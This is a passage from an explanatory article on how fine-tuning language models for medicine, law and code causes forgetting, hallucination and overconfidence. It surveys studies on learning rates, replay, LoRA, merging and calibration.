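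By contrast, the lowest scores, such as Meditron-7B's on the NEJM cases and FinMA's on financial statements, are weak evidence of how much the models know about medicine or finance. A hospital or bank would still have reason to avoid a model that can't give a usable answer, but better prompting or restricting the model's output might fix much of the problem.

Leaked test questions seem to have too small an effect to explain the frontier models' largest leads over specialized medical models. Exam practice could explain more of the gap on public multiple-choice tests, but not why clinicians preferred frontier models on the private hospital queries in the *Nature Medicine* study.

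The altered-question experiments all used medical material, so the results in law, finance and code are harder to judge. The models tuned on Tencent's code lost almost 11 points on HumanEval, but this drop is especially hard to interpret because HumanEval is an old public test and the parent models may have memorized some of its solutions. If tuning erased those solutions, part of the drop was lost memorization rather than lost programming skill. Testing the parent and tuned models on problems written after the parents' training would show how much programming skill the tuned models lost.

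## How does fine-tuning make a model lose abilities it had?

Fine-tuning can make a model lose old abilities because training measures errors only on the new data but changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Some lost abilities seem to be gone from the weights. Others remain in the weights, but the model no longer uses them when a prompt requires them. Reported losses range from almost nothing to more than 70 points, and much of that variation comes from developers' choices, such as how far each training step moves the weights.

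### How training on new data does the damage

SFT adjusts a model's weights to reduce one number, the loss. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, the loss over the training examples is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every desired answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those answers become less probable. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and works out the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way:

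$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, controls how far they move.

When a developer trains a medical model this way, every example is medical. The loss measures only how well the model does on those examples, so a step that makes it better at medicine and worse at French still lowers the loss, and training continues in the same direction. The model's abilities also share weights, so a change that improves its answers to dosing questions can affect its grammar or arithmetic.

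In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 2 million weights on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: adding them, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

The damage from a single step has a ceiling. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove, under some standard assumptions about the network, that

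$$\text{forgetting in one step} \;\le\; C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the current batch, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and forgetting means the rise in the model's loss on old tasks. The distance the weights move is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, which can't exceed a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. The limit on forgetting is therefore highest for examples to which the model assigns very low probability. If the loss falls from 4 to 1 during training, the main term halves. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a step can also leave other abilities unchanged or improve them, as training on code did for mathematics.

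Most of the improbability in the training text comes from a small share of its tokens. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the training answers in MedCalc, a set of questions that require a calculation from a patient's notes. The models they tested already gave most of the tokens a high probability. The exceptions were often specialist details, such as a factor for converting opioid doses. The model most needs to learn these low-probability tokens, and training on them also changes its weights the most.

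### Has the model lost the ability or stopped using it?

Another possible explanation, besides overwritten weights, is that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task a prompt calls for, while the ability itself survives. Kotha and colleagues argued this in 2024, according to the review of earlier findings in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025).

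In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. When a user typed "Hello, world!", a tuned model replied with an amount of carbohydrate. Training on a few thousand meals seems unlikely to have erased the model's ability to recognize a greeting. The model may instead have learned to treat every message as a meal description. Tang and colleagues describe this as forgetting, but they didn't test whether a different prompt would bring the ability back in the tuned model.

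The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to change the prompt without changing the weights. If the ability returns, training can't have erased it. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized for code might answer a question about US presidents and then add code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they restricted medical models to an answer letter. If the ability doesn't return, the result is less clear, because a better prompt might still have worked.

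Marek and colleagues provide evidence that overwriting also happens. A network can store only a limited amount of information, typically 2 to 4 bits per weight in modern language models. The researchers took two models with 6 million weights and pretrained one on 20 tokens of text per weight and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their existing predictions. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second, which had almost no spare capacity, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. It's hard to see why a fuller model would forget more if forgetting came only from misidentifying the task.

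Commercial models lie somewhere between these extremes. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per weight, so a small modern parent model may have less room for new material than an older one of the same size. For anyone who has already bought a specialist model, a better prompt may bring back an ability that the model has stopped using, but if training has overwritten the ability, someone has to retrain the model or combine it with another one.

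### Knowing the law and the arithmetic but failing to combine them

A fine-tuned model can also keep an old ability, learn new facts, and still fail on questions that need both. Suppose a user asks whether a private loan at 10% interest is legal in China. The model has to know that the legal limit is four times a market rate, multiply that rate of 3.6% by four, and see that 10% is below 14.4%. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that models trained on legal questions tended to recite the relevant article of law instead of finishing the calculation. Some quoted the correct article on divorce and then divided the couple's property wrongly.

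The researchers used LoRA to tune a general model on about 20,000 non-calculation questions on Chinese statutes. They then tested it on 199 questions that required choosing between two options and justifying the choice, and 200 that required a legal calculation. The table also includes DAS, a method that protects the parts of the network most important for general tasks, and ALoRA, the researchers' own version of LoRA, which can draw on all the preceding text when it adjusts each token. The second column of figures shows the percentage of correct choices, and the others measure word overlap with a reference answer, out of 100.

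| Model | Questions about statutes | Choosing the right option | Justifying the choice | Legal calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, untuned | 7.77 | 88.44 | 8.33 | 6.91 |
| LoRA | 29.79 | 68.34 | 16.42 | 19.67 |
| DAS | 26.80 | 88.44 | 8.33 | 5.85 |
| ALoRA | 30.97 | 87.44 | 19.84 | 19.16 |

A model trained with DAS, a method for preventing forgetting, learned about statutes and still chose the right option as often as before. But it was no better than the untuned model at justifying its choices, and slightly worse at legal calculation. Preventing forgetting was therefore not enough to make the model use its new knowledge.

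Word overlap is a poor measure of calculation because an answer can match the reference almost perfectly and still contain the wrong number, so the scores for LoRA and ALoRA may mostly reflect better legal wording. The tuned models also did not always fail to combine abilities. On 99 questions that included a false statement about the law, tuning with LoRA raised the model's score for spotting and correcting the error from 14.14 to 46.46, as judged by GPT-4.

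Adding general examples to the training didn't solve the problem in these experiments. The average score for justification and calculation fell from 18.05 to 16.28. Training on questions that need both abilities is probably a better solution. For instance, Qwen3-8B improved at tax calculations after Hu and colleagues trained it on worked legal examples.

### How much do models forget?

Average scores can hide forgetting. If a model forgets the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and learns 80 others, its average falls by only two points, but a doctor who needs one of the 100 forgotten answers is still worse off. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared almost 30 trained models with their starting versions on 12 public benchmarks and counted the questions that each model answered correctly before training but got wrong afterwards.

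Some of these changes are just luck, because a model may guess correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The researchers subtract an estimate of this effect:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

In this formula, $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is the number of answer options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 78%, the estimate is (0.2/3) × 0.22, or about 1.5 points. In the example above, 8.5 of the 10 points would count as real forgetting. The correction is probably too small. It assumes a lucky guess later turns into a mistake 22% of the time, but a model still guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time.

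Even with this small correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused some loss in every category of knowledge and improved little outside the specialist field. The mathematics models forgot more than the code models. Training general models to follow instructions or to reason step by step clearly improved their mathematics, but losses were larger on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less.

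In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported much heavier losses. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were tuned from: eight popular mathematics models and eight popular coding models from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and three nutrition models of their own. Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

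| Ability | Specialists tested | Parent | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | Mathematics | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Following explicit instructions | Coding | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | Coding | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Answering questions about a passage | Coding | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Replying in the user's language | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Recognizing a message that isn't about food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |

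The 33.2-point figure is an average of eleven measures, and the two on nutrition at the bottom of the table raise it considerably. Without them, the average loss is 23.7 points, which is still large and comes from models that people download. In the worst of the other nine, the coding model OCR-Nemotron-1.1-14B lost 73.4 points on questions in a conversation.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while many of Tang and colleagues' measures depend on following an instruction about format or language. Harmon and colleagues also read individual answers and traced several of the worst losses to weaker instruction following. For instance, one family of coding models gave a number instead of the required option letter. Most of the MeditronFO medical models showed the same weakness. Fine-tuning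 seems to harm instruction following more than factual knowledge.

Losses also vary by subject, even after very little training. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned three general models with 7 to 9 billion weights on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Accuracy on engineering questions fell by 9.3 to 12.0 points, while accuracy on history questions changed by less than one point. Two of the three models even got slightly worse at multiple-choice mathematics. But Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in the LIMO-tuned models they tested, which other developers had trained, so the size of these losses must depend on more than the dataset.

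To explain the pattern, Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one concept. In the Qwen model, 100 features accounted for a quarter of the change from tuning. The more a subject relied on the features that changed most, the more its score tended to change. Engineering questions often require calculation, so this fits the idea that forgetting spreads through shared parts of the network. The reported correlation, above 0.7, probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers calculated it using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes.

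### When fine-tuning does little harm

Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that much of the reported damage comes from learning rates that are too high. They tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on about 10,000 MedCalc examples. They measured general ability as the average of scores for instruction following, grade-school mathematics and programming. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent. It includes ordinary SFT, LoRA, a method that averages the weights of the parent and the tuned model, and the researchers' own method, TALR, which makes improbable tokens count less.

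| Method | Medical, low rate | General, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The high learning rate was five times the low one. With ordinary SFT, it raised medical accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31.2 points. Lin and colleagues note that many studies reporting severe forgetting had used the higher rate or an even larger one. *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) had already reported a similar trade-off, in which a higher rate improved medical translation from English to French but ruined translation between other pairs of languages.

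A low rate works less well when the model has to learn facts it has never seen. Prashant and colleagues tested this with biographical questions about 200 invented authors. The table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage of correct answers to these questions and its average change, in points, on four general tests.

| Method | Questions about the authors | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 53.5 | 0 |
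| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT with a low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| Averaging weights | 82.5 | −15.7 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Here the low rate prevented most of the forgetting but also most of the learning. This is consistent with the MedCalc result, because most of the MedCalc answers consisted of tokens to which the models already assigned high probability, whereas no model could have predicted an invented author's birthplace. The low-rate model may also have needed longer training. Marek and colleagues found that small models could reach the same result at a lower rate, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps.

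More passes through the training data can also help. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, it was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its instruction-following score was 68.9%, above its starting score of 64.2%, and its accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. A developer who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that mathematics training harms other abilities.

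This recovery does not always happen. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics. Another model in the study, InternLM2.5-20B, still followed instructions less well after eight passes than it did at the start. Because all these models started without instruction tuning, they also had less instruction-following ability to lose than the chat models that most developers specialize.

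Data quality had a large effect in the same study. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on NuminaMath, a collection of weaker solutions, lowered its instruction-following score to 52.8% and its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even made it slightly worse at mathematics. Variety in the training data also seems to limit forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix of problems, and heavy forgetting in the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code alone. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the Tencent models' losses after training on one company's code.

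### Do LoRA and reinforcement learning protect old abilities?

LoRA should limit forgetting because it restricts how the weights can change, but the results are inconsistent. On the invented authors, it forgot somewhat less than ordinary SFT and learned nearly as much. On MedCalc, it learned little at either learning rate, and at the low rate its general score was 20 points below ordinary SFT's. Both rates may have been too low for LoRA, which usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. Still, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they adapted a model with 205 million weights to mathematical text.

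Repeated fine-tuning makes forgetting worse. *GAIN* (2026) reports adapting a model to eight fields in sequence with LoRA, at a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting after a single field. By the end, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen by an average of 10.2% on the earlier material. A company that updates its specialized model every few months could have the same problem without noticing it after any one update.

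Developers often choose RL over SFT partly because they expect it to cause less forgetting. The usual explanation is that RL trains a model on answers it generated itself. Those answers were already fairly probable, so training mainly shifts probability among answers the model might have generated anyway. SFT can instead push the model towards text it would almost never have generated. This explanation is consistent with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL changes few weights, and with the stable multiple-choice scores of KMed-31B, which was also trained on its own answers.

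But the advantage of RL is less well established than this explanation suggests. Harmon and colleagues saw such similar forgetting after RL and SFT that they reported the two together. One of their worst cases was a mathematics model trained with RL, which sometimes produced random text in several languages. Ren, Wang and colleagues point out that studies favouring RL often trained the SFT models only briefly or on weak data. RL also has a limitation for specialist models, because a model that has never encountered a drug is unlikely to mention it in its answers, so the reward has nothing to reinforce.

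### What each remedy recovers and what it costs

Replay deals most directly with the missing part of the loss. The developer adds a second term that covers old or general material:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

*Minifinetuning* (2025) compares methods by the ratio of general performance lost to specialist performance gained. For Llama 3.1 8B tuned on biomedical articles, the ratio was 0.20 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.26 with LoRA and 0.02 with replay. On legal text, it was 0.23 with both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, and 0.04 with replay. Replay also slightly reduced the specialist gain.

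Most developers don't have the data a model was originally trained on, but Marek and colleagues found that the parent model can generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a medical trial report and some Python code. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalizing any change in its predictions on these passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

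Whether replay reduces forgetting depends on how the developer trains on the replay text. Marek and colleagues found that penalizing changes in the model's predictions worked as well on public data from Olmo 3 as on the model's own passages. But ordinary next-token training on the same public data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was then learning a second unfamiliar collection of text. Replay adds computation to every step, although it lets developers use a higher learning rate and finish in fewer steps. It also can't give a small, heavily trained model more capacity.

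A little replay can help if it covers the right subjects. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to the 817 mathematics problems, using the original model's answers as targets. The engineering examples recovered much of the loss in engineering, while the law examples made little difference because the model had lost almost nothing in law. It therefore helps to find out which abilities are at risk before choosing the replay data.

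Other remedies change how the model learns from the new data. TALR gives improbable tokens less influence, which helped on MedCalc at the high learning rate but kept the model from learning about the invented authors, since the new facts were the improbable tokens. FINCH, proposed by Prashant and colleagues, keeps every token but sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the loss, so the steps are short while the loss is high and lengthen as it falls. It learned the facts about the invented authors as well as ordinary SFT did, with almost no loss of general ability. Across all their experiments, it reduced forgetting by 93% on average and preserved calibration better. FINCH adds almost no overhead, but the evidence comes from its own developers, who tested it on two models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

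Merging needs no further training. The developer averages the parent's weights with the specialist's, in whatever proportion works best:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{parent}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{specialist}}$$

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that combining a language model with its tuned version preserved general knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' legal experiments, some merged models chose the right option more often than either the parent or the specialist, reaching up to 93% correct. On MedCalc, however, merging recovered general ability by giving up much of the medical gain. In the experiment with invented authors, merging lowered general scores below those of the tuned model alone. Harmon and colleagues also found that mixing in even a small share of the parent could do serious damage. Averaging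 two working networks doesn't necessarily produce one that works, particularly if training has moved their weights far apart.

Tang and colleagues use both models without changing any weights. The specialist answers the question first. The parent then receives the question, the specialist's answer, and an instruction to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. Across the 19 pairs, this kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. With the coding models, for example, instruction following rose from 45.1% to 74.8%, almost the parent's score, while accuracy on programming problems fell only from 55.5% to 53.4%.

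The combination can also succeed on problems that neither model solves alone. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, a specialist might get the answer right but use a capital letter when the prompt called for lowercase, and the parent could correct this. Small parents did so less reliably than large ones. However, both models have to run, one after the other, for every question, and the parent may fail to correct a specialist's wrong answer if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

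A specialist can also be paired with a general model it wasn't tuned from. When Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers of a tuned Qwen3-4B, Gemini's average error in estimating the nutritional content of meals fell from 17.44 to 14.08, which was lower than the error of either model alone. A developer can therefore give a small specialist's answers to a stronger general model, and the specialist's poor instruction following matters much less if the user never sees those answers directly.

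## Why do fine-tuned models state wrong answers with confidence?

Fine-tuned models state wrong answers with confidence partly because of how they learn from example answers. Training on facts a model doesn't already know can make it get other facts wrong, and also gives it practice at answering when it should say "I don't know". Familiar examples lead to overconfidence in a different way, because training keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gets right. General chat models are overconfident too, and there is still little evidence that medical or legal tuning makes their overconfidence worse.

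### Learning unfamiliar facts

Several researchers had suspected that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. If a model has no information about where a village is, but training rewards it for naming the right county, it may learn to give plausible answers even without any basis for them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

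They first had to work out which facts the model already knew. For each question, such as who founded a certain organization, they tried ten prompts with different worked examples. With each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

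The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. None of the test facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when all the fine-tuning examples came from one category. "Stopped early" means the researchers stopped fine-tuning when the model scored best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data.

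| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known facts wrong. Merely including unknown facts did little harm. The model learned them slowly, and when the researchers stopped early, it had learned so few that removing them from a mixed training set made almost no difference. The damage came as the model learned them, and it was roughly proportional:

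$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about four points. Learning unknown facts also made the model less accurate on other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

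Gekhman and colleagues then kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right when training was stopped early. The model retrained on the changed answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 correct answers instead of 43, but only about 22 wrong answers instead of 57. For a doctor, that would often be a good trade. The retrained model's accuracy on the questions it answered also didn't fall when training continued for 50 passes.

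The experiment tested one model on short factual questions and trained it for 50 passes through the data, which few developers would do. It measured accuracy, not the model's confidence. But the answers were bare facts with no expression of doubt, so a reader couldn't have told the newly wrong ones from the rest.

### Does the model learn to guess, or do new facts disturb old ones?

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned a habit of answering without grounds. A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different cause. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts,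 accuracy stayed at about 96%.

In one experiment, training a model on invented places lowered its accuracy on real places more when the invented names resembled real ones. Researchers assigned each invented place to a country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Training on 10,000 realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while training on 10,000 codes lowered it by 2.1. With a million invented places, the losses were 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes, even though the model learned every invented fact in both cases. Names that mixed realistic pieces with code fell in between. If training on unknown facts simply taught the model to guess, realistic names and codes should have done equal harm.

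Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start to place Milan in Greece too. Medical fine-tuning could be especially prone to this because related drugs often have similar names, but the researchers didn't test medical facts.

Interference explains the lost facts well, but it doesn't rule out a guessing habit. The experiment tested only facts the model used to know, so it can't show whether the model also began to guess more on questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 analysis, describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions much as they had learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. The "I don't know" experiment fits that finding. A specialized model could easily have both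 problems.

A developer can prevent most of the interference. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then added the unknown facts and penalized the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. The loss of old facts shrank from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalizing changes to the weights instead worked much less well. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, the researchers could train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. The model then learned the question format, kept 93% of the old facts and picked up almost none of the new ones.

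The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from the public Alpaca collection, the model's accuracy was 7.4 points below the best that any version reached during training, but only 2.6 points below where it started.

### Training a model on its own claims

If fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes harm, a developer might get better results from text that contains only facts the model already has some basis for. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests this with three general chat models of about 7 billion weights each, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

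The researchers compared training on Wikipedia articles with training on the models' own answers. They split each answer into single claims and removed doubtful ones using one of two methods. One method kept only the claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows the percentage of claims in the models' new medical definitions that Wikipedia supported.

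| Training text | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Wikipedia articles | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Own answers, checked with the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

All three models did best when trained on claims that the probe rated as true, even though the Wikipedia text contained fewer false claims. They scored 12 to 17 points higher than when trained on Wikipedia articles. On plot summaries, training Llama 2 on Wikipedia text lowered its score from 47.4% to 25.8%.

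Much of the improvement over the untrained models probably comes from making fewer claims. Llama 2's medical definitions shrank from about 68 claims to nine, and it declined to answer 17.5% of the time. Length explains the differences between training methods less well, because the researchers matched the number of claims in the training texts. The medical test covered only 100 terms, and the probe still needed some training examples checked against Wikipedia. The method also doesn't give the model new medical knowledge, so a hospital that needs a model to use information about a new drug would have to supply it another way, such as through retrieval.

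### How training pushes probabilities towards certainty

A model can become overconfident without learning any new facts. SFT lowers the loss, which is $-\log p$ for a desired answer with probability $p$. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a four-option question a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its top choice is already right, so it can't become more accurate on that question. But the loss can still fall:

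| Probability of the correct option | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

Every further pass through the data therefore pushes the probability up. The push weakens as the probability nears 1, but it never quite stops.

This would be harmless if the model were as accurate on new questions as on its training questions. Suppose its top choice is right on only 70% of new ones. If it always gives that choice a probability of 0.7, its average loss is

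$$0.7 \times 0.36 + 0.3 \times 2.30 = 0.94$$

If it gives its top choice 0.99, the correct option gets only about 0.003 whenever the model is wrong, and the average loss is

$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 5.70 = 1.72$$

On new questions, the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. But training lowers the loss on the training questions, which a model can learn to answer almost perfectly. Each training question also comes with a single desired answer and no indication of how sure an expert would be.

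Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, saw this happen when they tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions. When they trained the model on questions it could already answer, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. On questions from other tests, its average confidence eventually exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained it on unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and calibration was better.

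That seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found that unfamiliar facts did the harm. But they measured whether answers were right, whereas Wang and colleagues measured whether confidence matched accuracy. A model can forget facts and still have confidence scores that match its lower accuracy. Choosing different training data therefore doesn't easily solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the familiar examples, calibration improved on one test and got worse on another.

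### General chat models are overconfident too

A hospital can't avoid overconfidence by choosing a generalist, because every chat model has been through instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the models' usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE.

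Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error by about two points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by 32 points in the smallest Gemma. The difference seems to depend heavily on developers' training methods, though model size may also matter.

The same researchers found that a model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own. They showed each model identical answers, sometimes as its own earlier reply and sometimes in the user's message, and asked how likely each was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers shown as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

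General models are also overconfident on medical questions. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,816 English exam questions. The model's average confidence was 95%, but it got only 56% right. It was more than 99% confident on over two-thirds of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that every general vision-language model in its tests was overconfident about medical images, and that larger models were no better.

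Further fine-tuning has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares twelve ways of scoring a model's confidence before and after supervised fine-tuning. Some use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, and others measure how much the answer changes when the model responds several times. The paper tests them on six models and three tasks (translation, questions about a passage, and mathematics), which gives 216 combinations. After fine-tuning, the scores were worse at separating good answers from bad ones in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that improved.

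Before SFT, one model correctly said that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it said this never happens, with a score of 0.70. Scores based on probabilities tended to become too high, as we would expect from the loss, while scores based on repeated answers tended to become too low.

These results don't directly contradict the increase in ECE from instruction tuning. The study measures how well a score ranks answers by quality, and a model can be far too confident overall and still rank its answers well. The comparison with untuned models is also rough, since some of them weren't really attempting the task before SFT. Between the first and last passes of training, only two of the changes for the worse were significant. A confidence score that worked on the parent model may or may not work on the specialist.

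### A medical model that sees jargon everywhere

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of a medically fine-tuned model's confidence with its parent model's. Keng and Sun tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a version of it with further medical training, on terms from patients' records. One task was to choose a term's definition from five options, and the other was to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

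UltraMedical scored 74.1% on definitions and its parent scored 76.1%, a difference that could be chance. Neither model did well at identifying jargon. UltraMedical scored 53.1% and its parent 58.8%, while random guessing would have scored 50% because half of the terms were jargon. The parent stayed ahead when Keng and Sun reworded the question, removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant or swapped the order of the answers.

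The two models made opposite mistakes. UltraMedical misclassified 368 terms that its parent got right, and 367 of those were ordinary terms that it called jargon, such as "elevated" and "vaccination". The parent misclassified 197 terms that UltraMedical got right, and 196 of those were jargon that it took for ordinary language, such as "dressings" in its medical sense.

UltraMedical was also more confident in its mistakes than its parent. In these disagreements, the average margin between the scores for the two answers was 3.04 for UltraMedical and 1.64 for its parent, which with two options correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 84%. On both tasks, UltraMedical's high-confidence answers were right less often than its confidence implied, and this gap was larger than its parent's.

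Keng and Sun then looked for the cause inside the network. A model like this has 1,056 components that contribute directly to its output (1,024 attention heads and 32 larger blocks), and its score for each answer is the sum of their contributions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} w_j\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the contribution of component $j$ to that answer, and every $w_j$ is normally 1. The researchers could therefore measure how well each component would do the task alone, or change its influence without retraining the model.

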